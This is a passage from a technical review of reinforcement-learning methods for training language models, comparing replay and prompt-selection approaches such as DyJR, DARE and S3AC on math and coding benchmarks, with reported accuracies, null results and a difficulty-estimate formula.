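With DyJR, the 4-billion-parameter model used at least two strategies on 58% of the problems. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.1% over three runs, compared with 29.8% for GRPO and 32.6% for Ex-GRPO, the better of two methods that train directly on old successes. A version that kept DyJR's buffer but trained on the stored answers for reward also averaged 32.6%. Choosing which answers to store therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the penalty accounts for the rest, though this version was run only once. DyJR also scored higher in single runs on other tasks, by 3 and 5 points on two tests of writing database queries and by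 1 to 2 points on two programming benchmarks.

DyJR also worked better with fresh data, and its accuracy fell to 30.9% when it kept answers for 64 steps instead of 8. These limits are hard to compare between papers because a step can mean different things. Each DyJR step contains 36 parameter updates, so its eight-step window covers 288 updates.

### Null results and larger models

Most of these experiments trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on mathematics, and the tests on games, search, databases and programming used models no larger. Even at these sizes, the benefit of choosing prompts by difficulty is uncertain. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with six ways of estimating difficulty, always selecting prompts with an estimated success rate of 0.5. With most of them, the model learnt faster than with random selection, but final accuracy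 on 500 test problems was 67.9–69.8%, compared with 67.4% for random selection, a difference of at most 12 problems.

One reason may be that the estimates of the model's current success rate were poor. Two measurements of that rate, each using eight new rollouts, differed by about 0.17 on average. The five existing methods were off by more than 0.25, and their errors grew after about 40 steps as the model changed. The researchers' own method reduces the error by giving more weight to stored answers that the current model would still be likely to write. Its better estimates made learning faster, but the final accuracy was the same as with a much cruder method in which the model itself rated the difficulty.

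The choice of model can also make it hard to compare selection methods. Baroian and Berger trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a fixed set of 32 prompts at every step, and it did at least as well as when trained on all 13,000. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even when the rewards are random. If almost any training data helps a model, comparing selection methods on it is not very informative, so Baroian and Berger discarded their tests on this model. Goldilocks is more convincing in this respect because it also improved OLMo and Phi models.

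Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, worked at a much larger scale, with models of 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. The larger ones trained on science and instruction following as well as mathematics. Their method trains a critic that predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. Its prediction before the first word also serves as an estimate of difficulty, so prompt selection needs no network of its own. The estimated success rate is

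p̂ = (S + n·c) / (N + n)

where c is the critic's prediction, S and N are the prompt's past successes and attempts, and n sets how many attempts the prediction counts for. If the critic predicts 0.2, n is 4 and the model has solved the prompt 6 times out of 8, the estimate is 0.57. The method accepts a prompt with a probability that peaks at p̂ = 0.5 and never falls to zero. With a minimum of 10%, it would accept this prompt 98% of the time and one with an estimate of 0.05 27% of the time.

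Shen and colleagues report that selecting prompts this way worked better than uniform sampling and reduced the number of discarded answers. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 80.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4% for an improved version of GRPO. Selection explains only part of that gain, because the critic also changes how the model learns from every token. For the 397-billion-parameter model, they sampled prompts uniformly, so its improvement from 85.1% to 87.3% on five benchmarks came from the critic and the rest of the training recipe.
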